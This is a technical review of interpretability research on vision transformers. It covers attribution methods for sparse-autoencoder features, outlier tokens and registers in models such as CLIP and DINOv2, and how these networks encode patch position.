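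### Tracing an activation back to the image

Han and colleagues used Causal Feature Explanation to trace "Despair" from the floor to the spilled pills. The method scores the input patches, and the resulting map is the feature's effective receptive field for that picture.

To compute the scores, the researchers tried four attribution methods. The most successful was AttnLRP, which treats the activation as a fixed amount of credit and passes it backwards, first through the autoencoder's encoder and then through the transformer, one layer at a time. Apart from a small term that prevents division by zero, the rule for a linear step with inputs $x_i$ and weights $W_{ij}$ is

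$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i W_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k W_{kj}}\, R_j$$

The method divides the credit $R_j$ of each output $j$ among the inputs in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays the same. Attention also multiplies two quantities that depend on the image, the attention weights and the values, and the method gives half of the credit to each. A patch therefore receives credit both for the information it contributed to the floor token and for its effect on how strongly that token attended to each patch.

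Han and colleagues checked the maps with an insertion test. They began with a blank image, pasted in patches from the original in order of their attribution scores, and recorded how quickly the feature's activation returned. They repeated this with patches in order of the feature's own activation, the order the usual labelling procedure relies on. Attribution order restored the activation faster across the layers of a CLIP model. It did slightly better even for features that fire on the content they represent.

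This is good evidence against inferring a feature's meaning from where it activates. It is weaker evidence that the attribution maps are correct, because ranking patches by activation is easy to outperform. If a feature activates on bare floor because of spilled pills, that ranking puts the floor first, and almost any method that finds the pills will do better.

The maps do make some puzzling features easier to interpret. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, describes a CLIP feature whose strongest patches seem arbitrary. Its effective receptive field falls on three round objects in one picture, on two dogs and a person in another, and on the printed digit 3 on a ball in a third. The researchers label the feature "Three". Another feature's strongest patches come from scenes with knights, and the map narrows this down to the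 metal texture of the armour. The method also works for features on the class token, which has no image location to inspect.

The hand count from the first section used these maps. Its share of non-local features peaked at about 14%, close to the 15% that Ro and colleagues found for their own CLIP-L/14 model, but the match means little. The teams used different training runs of the network, different autoencoders and different layers. They also used different criteria, with one team counting features whose location didn't match their causes and the other counting features whose location was unstable. Even if the 100 features were a random sample, a count of 14 would be compatible with a true share of about 9% to 22%. The sample probably wasn't representative, because Han and colleagues used a Matryoshka autoencoder. This type trains nested dictionaries, so the first features in the list have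 to be useful on their own and tend to be more general than later ones.

### How reliable is the trace?

The method's original name included the word "causal", but attribution doesn't change the image. It divides credit using a single pass through the network, and the result depends on the rules for dividing it. Kim and colleagues renamed the method Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation and now write of "attributional evidence". They also describe the insertion test more cautiously, as a proxy for whether the chosen patches are sufficient to produce the activation. Patches can be sufficient without being necessary, because other parts of the image might have produced the same activation.

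The insertion test changes the image, but in an unnatural way. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, examined its usual use, measuring how quickly a classifier's answer returns as patches are added to a blank canvas. On a convolutional network, they found that 80% of the score came from images very unlike those the network normally represents. This is unsurprising when most of the canvas is still blank, but it means the test may give the highest scores to whichever patches make the input look normal soonest. The same concern should apply when the test measures a feature's activation, perhaps more so if the feature depends on context, because a blank canvas is a strange context.

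AttnLRP also has problems of its own. The credit it assigns can depend on how a network groups its multiplications. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$. If a network computes it as $(2 \times 3) \times 4$, the half-and-half rule gives the three inputs credits of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $2 \times (3 \times 4)$, they get 12, 6 and 6. Yet the function is the same, and setting any one input to zero makes the result zero in both cases.

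A study by You and colleagues compared AttnLRP's scores in a language model with the effect of removing each input in turn. The correlation was 0.22 on a benchmark of short sentences, compared with 0.52 for a simpler rule that gives no credit to the attention weights. On longer texts the two rules were nearly equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. Most of the simpler rule's gain came in the middle and later layers, and Han and colleagues found most of their non-local features in the later layers. However, this experiment used text, not images, and removing one input at a time is an imperfect standard. If a picture contains two frowning faces and either is enough to activate a feature, removing one changes nothing, although both are relevant.

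In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) compared 14 attribution methods on 10 network designs and found no earlier method that was reliable across all families of vision transformer. The failures they report for AttnLRP arise in designs that merge patches or restrict attention to windows, so they don't directly affect a plain transformer such as CLIP's. They also found that maps still highlighted the right object even when the credit had shrunk to zero or grown several times over, so a map that highlights the pills can look convincing even when the calculation behind it is wrong.

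Even a perfect division of credit among the patches would not show how they work together. Suppose one feature multiplies evidence of 4 from the pills by evidence of 6 from the face, while another adds evidence of 12 from each. Both reach an activation of 24, and AttnLRP assigns 12 to the pills and 12 to the face in both cases, so the maps are identical. A feature that needs a combination of objects can therefore have the same effective receptive field as one that only adds up evidence from associated objects, and the only way to tell them apart is to edit the picture. Removing the pills lowers the multiplying feature's activation to 0 but the adding feature's only to 12.

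### Where the measures disagree

The table below lists the expected CDS and effective receptive field for some contrasting features of CLIP-B/16. The entries follow from the definitions and are not measurements.

| What makes the feature fire | CDS | Effective receptive field |
|---|---|---|
| Blue feathers on the patch itself | Near 0 | The feathers |
| One place in the frame, whatever is there | About 0.08, which counts as local | The patch at that place |
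| The presence of an object, with activation everywhere except on it | Near 0 | The object, if the attribution is accurate |
| Image-wide information stored on a plain patch | High if the storage place changes between crops | The patches that supplied the information |

Attribution works better for features that depend on a distant object but have a stable activation map. The CDS is more useful for testing whether the location where a feature fires is meaningful, because one image cannot show that the feature would have fired elsewhere after a tiny shift. The CDS is also easier to apply at scale. Ro and colleagues used it to score every feature in their dictionaries, whereas Han and colleagues, who used attribution, needed a forward and a backward pass for each activation and sorted the results by hand.

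Neither measure isolates the effect of position. An effective receptive field has one entry per patch but no separate entry for the position embedding, which the network adds to the patch token at the start. If a feature fires because of where a patch lies, the map either includes that effect in the patch's entry or omits it.

### Newer measures

Two papers from late 2026 address some of these gaps, though neither offers a replacement for the CDS. In *A Patch is More Than a Token*, Wang and Ma (2026) observed each patch in 32 views, varying the size and shape of the crop, the patch's position in it and the surroundings. They used 16 of the views to find the main directions in which the patch's token varies. Across four sizes of DINOv3 and two sets of 4,096 patches, these directions explained between 70.8% and 79.6% of the variation in the other 16 views. Directions from a different patch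 explained less. The effect of context on a token therefore follows a pattern specific to the patch.

Wang and Ma studied whole tokens rather than features. They also changed scale, position and surroundings together, so their results can't show which matters most. But their views would work well for studying features. Running an autoencoder on all 32 tokens would show how much a feature's strength varies at one patch, which the CDS cannot show. It would also use many more observations per picture than a single pair of crops.

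In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) scale a feature up or down in the patch tokens and decode the altered tokens into an image. They replace a token $x$ with $x + (\gamma - 1)f_k(x)\,d_k$, which becomes the removal formula from the first section when the scaling factor $\gamma$ is 0. The change in the decoded image helps distinguish features that fire on the same patches, such as one for the presence of a pattern and one for its density.

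To test these images as explanations, Gu and colleagues had a language model predict which of two similar pictures would activate a given feature more strongly. For DINOv3 features and pictures of birds, its accuracy was 73.0% when given examples of strong and weak activation, and 74.8% when also given the decoded images, compared with 50% for guessing. On ImageNet, adding the decoded images reduced accuracy from 76.9% to 76.2%. The method shows what a feature contributes to the tokens, but not which part of the picture activated it. The researchers also left out every feature with more than 20% of its activation on the background, which would exclude many features like "Despair".

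## Are highly context-dependent features about the scene, or about how the network stores information?

Many of the features whose activation jumps when the crop shifts by one patch are most active on outlier tokens, the few patch tokens with unusually large norms. This is consistent with the features reflecting how the network stores information, because a small change to the image can change which patches the network uses for storage. The evidence for this explanation is strong, but it doesn't establish what information is stored.

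### The discovery of outlier tokens

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that a method for finding objects without labels worked well with DINO but surprisingly badly with its successor, DINOv2. They traced the problem to a few patch tokens with unusually large norms. In the largest DINOv2 model, most tokens had output norms below 100, but 2.37% had norms above 150, and the norms of these outliers were roughly ten times those of the other tokens. The outliers emerged around layer 15 of 40, after about a third of the training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They tended to lie on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background.

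The researchers then trained linear probes on single tokens. The probes predicted a token's position in the grid correctly 41.7% of the time for ordinary tokens and 22.8% for outliers. Outliers were also worse for reconstructing the pixels of their own patch, but much better for identifying what the whole image showed. On a dataset of car models, probes were right 10.8% of the time with one ordinary token, 85.2% with one outlier and 91.5% with the class token.

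Darcet and colleagues concluded that large networks learn to recognise redundant patches, discard their local detail and use their tokens to store and process information about the whole image. To test this, they added registers, which are extra tokens that belong to no patch and are discarded at the output. When trained with registers, DINOv2, DeiT-III and OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP) no longer produced outlier patches. On one benchmark, the share of objects located correctly with the help of DINOv2 rose from 35.3% to 55.4%.

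### How far outliers move

To measure how stable the outliers are, Ro and colleagues made two crops of each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one patch apart, as they did for the CDS. They recorded the class token's attention to each shared patch, separated the attention on outliers from the rest, and computed how far each kind moved between the crops. The distances below are in patches.

| Model | Attention to ordinary tokens | Attention to outlier tokens |
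|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.50 | 5.39 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 1.33 | 4.41 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | 1.49 | 5.18 |
| DINOv2 (Base) | 0.61 | 6.96 |
| DeiT3 (Base) | 0.38 | 5.97 |
| SigLIP 2 (Base) | 3.75 | 7.18 |

For comparison, two random points on CLIP-B/16's shared grid are just under 7 patches apart on average, so a one-patch shift moves its outliers almost as far as placing them at random would. Part of the contrast with ordinary tokens comes from the measure itself, because attention to outliers is concentrated on a few patches and one relocation moves much of it. Ordinary attention is spread over many patches, so small changes partly cancel out. But outliers that stayed in place would still score near zero.

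High-CDS features activate much more strongly on outlier tokens than on other tokens. In CLIP-B/16, their activation as a group averages 83.45 on outliers and 1.66 elsewhere, while low-CDS features average 10.39 on outliers and 31.51 elsewhere. High-CDS features therefore account for about 89% of the activation on outliers but only 5% on other tokens. When Ro and colleagues subtracted these features from the tokens, the large norms at the outlier locations mostly disappeared in CLIP-B/16 and CLIP-L/14.

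The version of CLIP for larger images is an exception. Its high-CDS features are also more active on outlier tokens, but so are its low-CDS features, at 89.31 compared with 50.89 elsewhere. Ro and colleagues suggest that this model has learned local features for plain background, which outliers share with the patches around them. A feature can therefore be active on outlier tokens without having an unstable location.

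Outliers may also inflate the number of high-CDS features. In the largest DINOv2 model, they are only 2.37% of the tokens, but they account for about 70% of the total squared norm because their norms are ten times larger. Training a sparse autoencoder to minimise squared error on tokens like these, without rescaling them first, strongly favours using many features to represent outliers. The 29% of CLIP-B/16's features that score highly may therefore exaggerate how much of the model's content is image-wide.

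### A few neurons set the location

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found how a base-sized OpenCLIP model selects these patches. The outliers appear in layer 6, just after the small network that processes each token separately. Fewer than ten of that network's neurons were consistently very active on the patches that became outliers. The researchers call these register neurons, and they also found some in earlier layers.

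To test whether these neurons cause the outliers, the researchers copied each neuron's highest activation to a chosen patch and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The outlier then appeared on the chosen patch. They could also arrange several outliers in the shape of a heart. Randomly chosen neurons had little effect, even when given equally strong activations. In DINOv2-L, fewer than 25 neurons stood out in the same way, and editing register neurons also moved the outliers.

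Jiang and colleagues also moved the outliers out of the picture, into an extra token that started as a vector of zeros. They call this token a test-time register because it requires no retraining. OpenCLIP still named 71.3% of ImageNet pictures correctly without task-specific training, so it evidently does not need its outliers to be in any particular part of the picture.

However, turning a patch into an outlier erases what the patch showed. People can fool CLIP by writing the wrong name on an object, and in one test this worked on 50.5% of pictures. When the researchers moved the outliers onto the writing, the attack's success rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they covered the writing (7.6%). This direct intervention supports the probe results of Darcet and colleagues.

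Because the network can store information in arbitrary places, a "kitchen" feature would be just as much about kitchens if it fired on a blank wall as if it fired on a stove. Where a feature fires is therefore not evidence for or against scene knowledge. The "despair" feature may be an example, since it fires on bare floor, the kind of surface where outlier tokens form, but we would need that token's norm to know.

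### Does the network use what it stores?

Outliers contain information about the image. Jiang and colleagues trained ImageNet probes on single tokens from DINOv2-L and got 84.5% accuracy from an outlier, 73.3% from a central patch and 85.6% from the class token. A probe on a test-time register also reached 84.5%, so the information had moved with the outlier.

It is less clear whether the network relies on this information. When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons to zero without providing another place for the outliers, OpenCLIP's accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. They then averaged the test-time register's key and value vectors over 1,000 images and supplied this fixed pair to attention for every image. Accuracy returned to 71.3%, so the earlier drop is not strong evidence that the model needs the stored information.

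The fixed pair contained nothing about the particular picture, so this model needed a target for its attention more than it needed image-specific content. One likely reason is that attention weights must add up to 1, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when there is nothing useful to collect. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey of tokens that attract attention in this way, describes a view that their huge activations are bias terms that hardly change between inputs.

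One similarity figure that seems to support that view even more strongly is misleading. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, compared registers across images in the largest DINOv2 model. The register with the largest norm had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images, as if it held the same thing every time, but they showed that a few enormous entries dominate the comparison.

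Suppose two registers share one entry of 100, and each also has an image-specific part of length 3, with the two parts at right angles. Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{100^2}{100^2 + 3^2} \approx 0.9991$$

If a later step shrinks the shared entry to 1 and leaves the rest unchanged, the similarity becomes $1/(1 + 9) = 0.1$. The network similarly rescales each token before attention and reduces the largest entries. The vectors that attention uses can therefore differ between images even when the raw tokens look identical.

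Lappe and Giese then tested how much the registers contribute to the model's output by letting the class token in the last layer attend only to patches or only to registers. Patches alone gave nearly the normal output in the two smaller DINOv2 models, but not in the two larger ones. In the largest, registers alone came closer to the normal output than patches alone did. For one picture, the patch-based output had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the normal output, so the two were essentially unrelated.

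This does not contradict the experiment with the fixed pair, which used a much smaller OpenCLIP model. A larger model may depend on stored content that a smaller one doesn't need. However, Lappe and Giese blocked attention only in the last layer. By then the registers have gathered information from the patches, so their experiment shows which route the information takes at the end but not where it came from.

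### What registers contain

Fel and colleagues studied what registers contain using the same dictionary in which they found the "Elsewhere" features. They used a base-sized DINOv2 model, which turns each picture into 261 tokens: 256 patches, one class token and four registers. They trained a single sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features on all of these tokens, from 1.4 million ImageNet pictures. Each feature's direction had to be a weighted average of real tokens (in practice, of 128,000 typical ones), which makes dictionaries more consistent from one training run to the next. The dictionary explained over 88% of the variance in the tokens.

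To find features that belong to one type of token, the researchers measured how each feature's activation was distributed over the 261 positions. If $p_t$ is the share of its activation at position $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{t=1}^{261} p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that is equally active on every token has an entropy of about 8.0 bits. One that is active only on the four registers, and equally on each, has 2 bits, and one that is active on a single token has 0. Most features had high entropy. Those with low entropy included some tied to parts of the image grid, one that was active only on the class token, and hundreds that were active only on registers.

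The strongest examples of these register-only features shared a style of lighting, motion blur, rippling reflections on water, wide-angle distortion, a shallow depth of field or an artistic style. They had little to do with particular objects. Each of these properties affects most of a picture, so it makes sense for the network to record it once instead of on every patch. Such features depend on the whole image, but they describe the photograph more than the situation it shows, and they are neither inferences about a scene nor records of which objects appear together.

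Registers can also contain information about objects. A register-only feature is by definition never active on a patch, so the category excludes any feature that registers share with patches showing an object. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that registers hold plenty of object information, since probing a trained register in DINOv2-L gave 83.1% accuracy on ImageNet.

The labels for register-only features come from looking at example pictures, but later experiments support them. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) trained networks to turn DINOv2's tokens back into images. From the four registers alone, a decoder recovered some colour and texture but lost most of the objects and layout. When a decoder received the patch tokens of one picture with registers from a recoloured copy, the average colour of the output moved about halfway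 towards that of the copy. With registers from a different picture, brightness moved towards that picture's in 19 of 20 cases, and a measure of fine detail did so in all 20.

This is good evidence that registers carry information about overall appearance. The missing objects are weaker evidence that registers lack information about objects, because registers could encode that a picture contains a dog without encoding enough detail to draw that particular dog in the right place.

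Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion less directly in *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation*. They found that values vary more smoothly from one entry of a token's vector to the next in test-time registers than in the class token or the average patch. They acknowledge that this smoothness has no direct connection with smoothness across a picture. Their more relevant result is a moderate correlation between the smoothness of the vector and the share of broad, gradual variation in the picture's pixels.

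*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence for the opposite view. The researchers trained separate autoencoders on registers and outliers in the small DINOv2 model and concluded that register features represent high-level concepts, while outlier features represent texture and background. Removing the five most active register features reduced the similarity between the original and altered patch tokens by 48.17%, compared with 0.31% for outlier features.

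There are good reasons to doubt this division:

- The small DINOv2 model had no clear outliers when Darcet and colleagues examined its output. Varma and colleagues took the 2.37% of tokens with the largest norms, a rule that selects some tokens in any model, so many of theirs may have been ordinary.
- A language model labelled the features by describing the patches on which they were most active. Outliers usually form on plain background, so this method would produce labels such as "texture" whatever the tokens contained.
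- Removing the five least active register features did almost as much damage, at 47.05%. The damage therefore can't depend much on what the features mean, as the researchers themselves conclude.

### Other architectures

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) repeated the original tests on a wider range of models. It confirmed most of the findings for the largest DINOv2 model, but not the link between outliers and model size. Smaller OpenCLIP and DeiT3 models also had outliers, while the small and base DINOv2 models did not. Ro and colleagues found unstable outliers in the base DINOv2 model, but they examined the second-to-last layer instead of the output.

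The reassessment also included two hierarchical designs, Swin and PVT, in which patches can't all exchange information freely at full resolution. Swin limits attention to small windows that shift between layers, and PVT reduces the resolution in stages. For each model, the researchers treated the 2% of tokens with the largest norms as outliers and trained ImageNet probes on single tokens. Swin and PVT have no class token, so their last column uses the average of all tokens.

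| Model | Ordinary token | Outlier token | Class token or average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 50.0% | 68.3% | 81.6% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 59.2% | 69.5% | 75.8% |
| DeiT3-M | 69.2% | 79.0% | 81.1% |
| DINOv2-S (no clear outliers) | 55.6% | 57.0% | 74.8% |
| Swin-S (hierarchical) | 74.1% | 76.2% | 82.0% |
| PVT-b2 (hierarchical) | 69.3% | 63.5% | 80.9% |

In the plain models with clear outliers, an outlier token carries far more information about the image than an ordinary token does. In Swin, the advantage is only two points, and outliers preserve the pixels of their own patch slightly better than other tokens do. In PVT, outliers are worse than ordinary tokens for identifying the image, but a probe can recover their position perfectly. Baxevanakis and colleagues suggest that these outliers may help PVT preserve the coarse layout as it reduces the resolution. A large norm is therefore a sign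 that a token stores information about the whole image in plain vision transformers, but not in every design.

Image-wide information also reaches tokens with ordinary norms. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, searched each picture for the patch token most similar to the class token. In a standard vision transformer, this patch lay inside the box around the main object in only 42.7% of pictures, compared with 68.4% for a convolutional network. Adding registers removed the large norms, but the figure was still only 41.5%. Similarly, Siméoni and colleagues found that patch tokens in DINOv3 grew more similar to the class token although their norms stayed stable.

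One experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that the evidence comes from the object, although they call the background a shortcut. They masked the patches most similar to the class token, which were mostly background, and accuracy did not fall even when they hid up to 70% of the picture. Masking the least similar patches instead reduced accuracy by as much as 60%. If the background pixels had supplied the evidence, hiding them should have lowered accuracy. More likely, attention copies information about the object into background tokens, as the researchers also propose. Limiting attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller model made the most similar patch fall on the object more often (59.8% instead of 50.1%), but accuracy dropped from 72.3% to 63.9%.

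### Is storage a step towards understanding the scene?

Those who favour the scene-inference reading can accept all of this and still object to treating storage as a rival explanation. Understanding a scene means combining evidence from different parts of a picture, and the network has to store the result somewhere. On this view, one would expect a network that infers something about the scene to have outliers and registers. The results for the largest DINOv2 models support the objection, because their image-level output depends heavily on registers.

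Outlier tokens can also store information about the type of scene. Darcet and colleagues trained probes to classify scenes from single tokens. On the SUN dataset, the probes reached 78.5% accuracy from an outlier token, 78.6% from the class token and 37.7% from an ordinary patch token. On Places205, another scene dataset, the outlier's advantage over an ordinary patch token was much smaller, at 55.1% compared with 53.1%, and the class token reached 66.4%.

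The objection is sound, but a network would need image-wide storage just as much to use spatial statistics. If it identified scenes from a list of objects, as Greene's classifier did, it would also have to collect evidence from the sink, the stove and the frying pan in one place. Both readings predict image-wide storage, so finding it does not favour either.

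## How much of the response is knowledge of where things sit in a photograph?

Position statistics are the simplest regularities that could make a feature depend on more than the contents of its own patch. Photographers usually put their subject near the middle of the frame and hold the camera level, so sky tends to be at the top and ground at the bottom. A network could learn to treat a plain blue patch as sky in the top row and as water in the bottom row without learning anything about the rest of the scene.

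A network can use a patch's position to predict what usually appears there, but it also needs positions to work out which patches are neighbours. It would need them for this even if every object were equally common everywhere in the frame. So when researchers find position information in a network, or impair the network by scrambling that information, position statistics are only one possible explanation.

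### Measuring reliance on position

Bruintjes and van Gemert (2025), in *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*, say that a dataset has position bias if knowing where objects are makes its images easier to classify. EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, should have almost none, because a river or a highway can cross the picture anywhere. SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, has a lot, because its pictures often show several digits and the correct label is always the middle one. Ordinary photographs should fall in between, since their subject is often but not always in the centre.

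To measure how much a trained classifier relies on position, they developed Position-SHAP. It builds on SHAP, a method that replaces different combinations of inputs with uninformative values and divides the credit for the output according to how the output changes. For the image, the uninformative value is an average over other images. The position embeddings are the same for every image, so averaging them would change nothing, and the researchers shuffle them among the patches instead. If $\phi_P$ is the credit that goes to the position embeddings and $\phi_I$ the credit that goes to the image, then

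$$\text{Position-SHAP} = \frac{\phi_P}{\phi_P + \phi_I}$$

Suppose a classifier gives the right class a score of 0.9 on an intact image, 0.6 after shuffling only the position embeddings, 0.2 after replacing only the image, and 0.1 after doing both. Restoring the position embeddings adds 0.1 without the original image and 0.3 with it, an average of 0.2. Restoring the image adds 0.5 without the original position embeddings and 0.7 with them, an average of 0.6. Position-SHAP is then $0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25$.

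Bruintjes and van Gemert checked Position-SHAP on a dataset they call CIFAR-10-Position. They shrank small labelled photographs and placed each one in a corner of a larger frame, using a fixed corner for some classes and a random corner for others. Position-SHAP was higher on average for the fixed-corner classes (p < 0.01), although the two groups overlapped. It was above zero even for the random-corner classes, because the network still used position embeddings to link neighbouring patches.

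The results on real datasets were as expected. Networks trained on satellite images had low scores and were more accurate without position embeddings. Those trained on house numbers had high scores and were much less accurate without them, and those trained on ordinary photographs lost a smaller amount of accuracy. On EuroSAT, removing the embeddings and randomly distorting the training images raised accuracy from 90.7% to 92.4%. Part of that gain may come from the distortions, but a learned multiplier that let the network shrink its position embeddings raised accuracy to 91.8% with no other change.

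Rotary encoding, which gives attention only the relative positions of patches, did slightly better still on EuroSAT, at 93.3%. The gap is small and comes from three training runs, but it suggests that the arrangement of patches can help even when their place in the frame is uninformative.

A small classifier trained on ImageNet had a Position-SHAP of about 0.2, so roughly a fifth of the credit went to position. The share due to position statistics is probably smaller, because shuffling the patches removes information about both where each patch sits in the image and which patches adjoin it, and the score combines the two effects. The calculation is also more than 5,000 times slower than running the network normally, which limits it to small models.

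### Reading position from the tokens

Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026), in *What DINO Saw*, looked for position in the tokens of larger models. They used 100 microscope images of materials such as powders, fibres and porous sponges. These look much the same throughout, so the content of a patch gives little clue to its location. For each image, the researchers trained a linear probe on about 2.5% of the patches to predict their horizontal and vertical coordinates, and tested it on patches it had not seen. The score is

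$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert p_i - \hat{p}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert p_i - \bar{p} \rVert^2}$$

where $p_i$ is the true position of patch $i$, $\hat{p}_i$ the predicted one and $\bar{p}$ the average position. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the centre scores 0.

The small DINOv2 model scored 0.80. On a grid 50 patches wide, that means a typical error of six or seven patches along each axis, which is accurate enough to tell left from right and top from bottom but not to identify the exact patch. A few of the 384 entries in each token rose almost steadily across the image, whatever it showed. A probe trained on one micrograph scored 0.59 on another and 0.49 on a photograph of an everyday texture, so a large part of the position code is the same from image to image.

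DINOv3 and a masked autoencoder had similar biases. CLIP and DeiT had much lower biases and lacked the ramp-like entries. *AutoRASOR* (2026), a paper on automating an electron microscope, independently reports the bias in DINOv3. On average across 45 micrographs, DINOv3's tokens near the edge resembled other edge tokens, and the effect grew stronger in later layers.

### Does the bias come from photographs or from the network?

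Pawlowsky and colleagues also tested the models on white noise and got scores similar to those for micrographs. White noise contains no sky, ground or subject, so the position signal must come from how the network itself encodes position. The network may have learned to preserve that signal from training on photographs, but the signal appears even when the input has no photographic content.

The type of position encoding affects where in the network positional information builds up. DINOv2 adds its position embeddings once, at the start, and its individual entries become less positional with depth, whereas DINOv3 applies rotary encoding in every layer and its entries become more positional. Rotary encoding supplies only relative positions, which don't show where in the frame a patch lies, but Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026), in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, found that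 the edge of the image provides the missing reference point. After four layers of rotary models, their probes identified the row or column of border patches with 95–100% accuracy, compared with only 14–56% for interior patches. A patch on the left edge has no neighbours to its left, and attention can pass that information inwards.

But architecture can't be the whole explanation, because DeiT and DINOv2 both add learned position embeddings at the start, yet much less position information remains in DeiT's output. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers*, separated position from content in the tokens and similarly found that DINOv2 preserves the grid as a two-dimensional sheet across its layers, whereas supervised models compress it into something closer to a line.

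A plausible reason is that predicting hidden patches requires DINOv2 and masked autoencoders to keep track of which patch is which until late in the network, which DeiT and CLIP don't have to do. But Pawlowsky and colleagues haven't tested this explanation, and the image encoder of SAM, a segmentation model, complicates it. That encoder also has a high position score, but it began as a masked autoencoder and then learned from human-guided segmentation, so either stage could be responsible.

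A strong position signal doesn't always have much effect on a task. Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026), in *INSID3*, noticed that DINOv3 tokens from the left side of one picture tended to match tokens from the left side of another, even when the pictures were unrelated. They fed the model an image of random noise, found the main directions in which the resulting tokens varied, and removed those directions from the tokens of real pictures. They then tested the tokens by matching corresponding points on similar objects in different pictures. For the base-sized DINOv3 model, removing the directions raised the share of points matched correctly from 45.0% to 50.0%, so position had been causing some of the errors.

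The same correction improved matching by at most 0.3 points for DINOv2, although probes can easily read position from the model's tokens. The correction removes 500 directions, far more than it takes to encode two coordinates, so some of what it removes may not be positional.

### Features that record position

Fel and colleagues used the same entropy measure that identified the register-only features to find features in DINOv2 that are active only in certain parts of the grid, such as the left side or the bottom. DINOv2's grid is 16 by 16, so a feature that fires evenly along one column has an entropy of $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. One that fires evenly over the left half has $\log_2 128 = 7$ bits, only slightly below the 8 bits of a feature that fires evenly everywhere. The measure is therefore good at finding features tied to a narrow strip but poor at finding those tied to a broader region.

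Low entropy doesn't prove that a feature represents position, because Fel and colleagues averaged activations over many pictures, and a feature for sky would also be most active near the top on average. They list both leftover position encoding and biases in the training data as possible explanations for these features.

Three other features are easier to interpret. They indicate whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom, and they are weakly active across the whole dataset regardless of what the pictures show, so they almost certainly represent position itself. The dictionary allows only about eight active features per token, so position must explain enough of the variation between tokens to be one of them.

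Position becomes coarser in later layers and isn't the main difference between tokens. A linear decoder could read a patch's exact location from DINOv2's tokens up to layer 8, but its accuracy collapsed after that. By the last layers, the position code had shrunk to two dimensions, roughly a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. Within a single picture, position matched the third to fifth largest directions of variation among the tokens. Researchers often colour patches by the largest directions to show how DINOv2 groups them into objects, and these maps stayed smooth when Fel and colleagues removed position from the tokens.

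Mannes and colleagues found a more complete set of position features near the start of four models that add position embeddings at the input. In a supervised model, 20 of the autoencoder's 3,840 features were selective for rows or columns. Most responded to a band of one or two rows or columns, and together these bands covered the grid in order. Setting all 20 features to zero reduced a probe's accuracy at identifying a patch's exact position from 99.7% to 22.9%.

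They then tested whether three of these models, all classifiers, use the features. Swapping each patch's position features with those of the patch at the same location in another picture lowered ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.7 points. Swapping them between patches of the same picture lowered it by 24 to 31 points more than the first swap did. In one example, the model's answer changed from a coffee pot to a water jug, although the pixels were the same.

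This can be consistent with the low position bias that Pawlowsky and colleagues found in supervised models, because they examined the output. A model can use position heavily in its early layers to assemble patches into shapes, yet retain little position information in its output. The swap also scrambles the arrangement of the patches, so it shows that the classifiers depend on how the parts of a coffee pot fit together, but not that they associate coffee pots with the middle of the frame.

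### What survives when position bias is reduced

Pawlowsky and colleagues retrained DINOv2 to see what it would lose without its position bias. They removed the position embeddings and gave every attention layer a penalty on distance, a method called ALiBi (attention with linear biases). In the notation of the first section, the attention weights become

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{D_h} - m\,\delta_{ij})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{D_h} - m\,\delta_{il})}$$

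where $\delta_{ij}$ is the distance between patches $i$ and $j$, scaled so that the largest distance is 1, and $m$ is 1. If two patches match a query equally well, the one at the maximum distance gets $e^{-1} \approx 37\%$ of the weight of one at zero distance. The researchers measured distances as if opposite edges of the image were joined. No patch is then closer to an edge than any other, which removes the reference point that rotary models use.

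They trained the altered network to reproduce the original network's tokens, with the four most positional entries set to zero. On held-out patches of micrographs, the position score fell from 0.80 to 0.00. For comparison, they trained another version without any position information.

The table shows how well linear probes on the frozen tokens segmented ordinary photographs. Each score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by their combined area and averaged over classes.

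| Model | Position information | VOC07 | VOC12 | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Learned embeddings | 0.680 | 0.762 | 0.240 |
| ALiBi version | Distances between patches | 0.692 | 0.769 | 0.239 |
| No-position version | None | 0.689 | 0.757 | 0.235 |

Removing the bias barely reduced performance on these benchmarks. This shows that a finished model can recognise and outline objects about as well without information about where in the frame they are. It doesn't show that a model could learn equally well from scratch without position embeddings, because both altered versions had learned from the original's tokens.

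Shifting the pictures gave a similar result. The researchers moved each picture so that whatever left the frame on one side came back on the other, then applied the probes they had already trained. DINOv2's score on VOC12 fell only from 0.762 to 0.760. If the probes had relied on sky being at the top or the subject in the centre, the shift should have lowered the score more.

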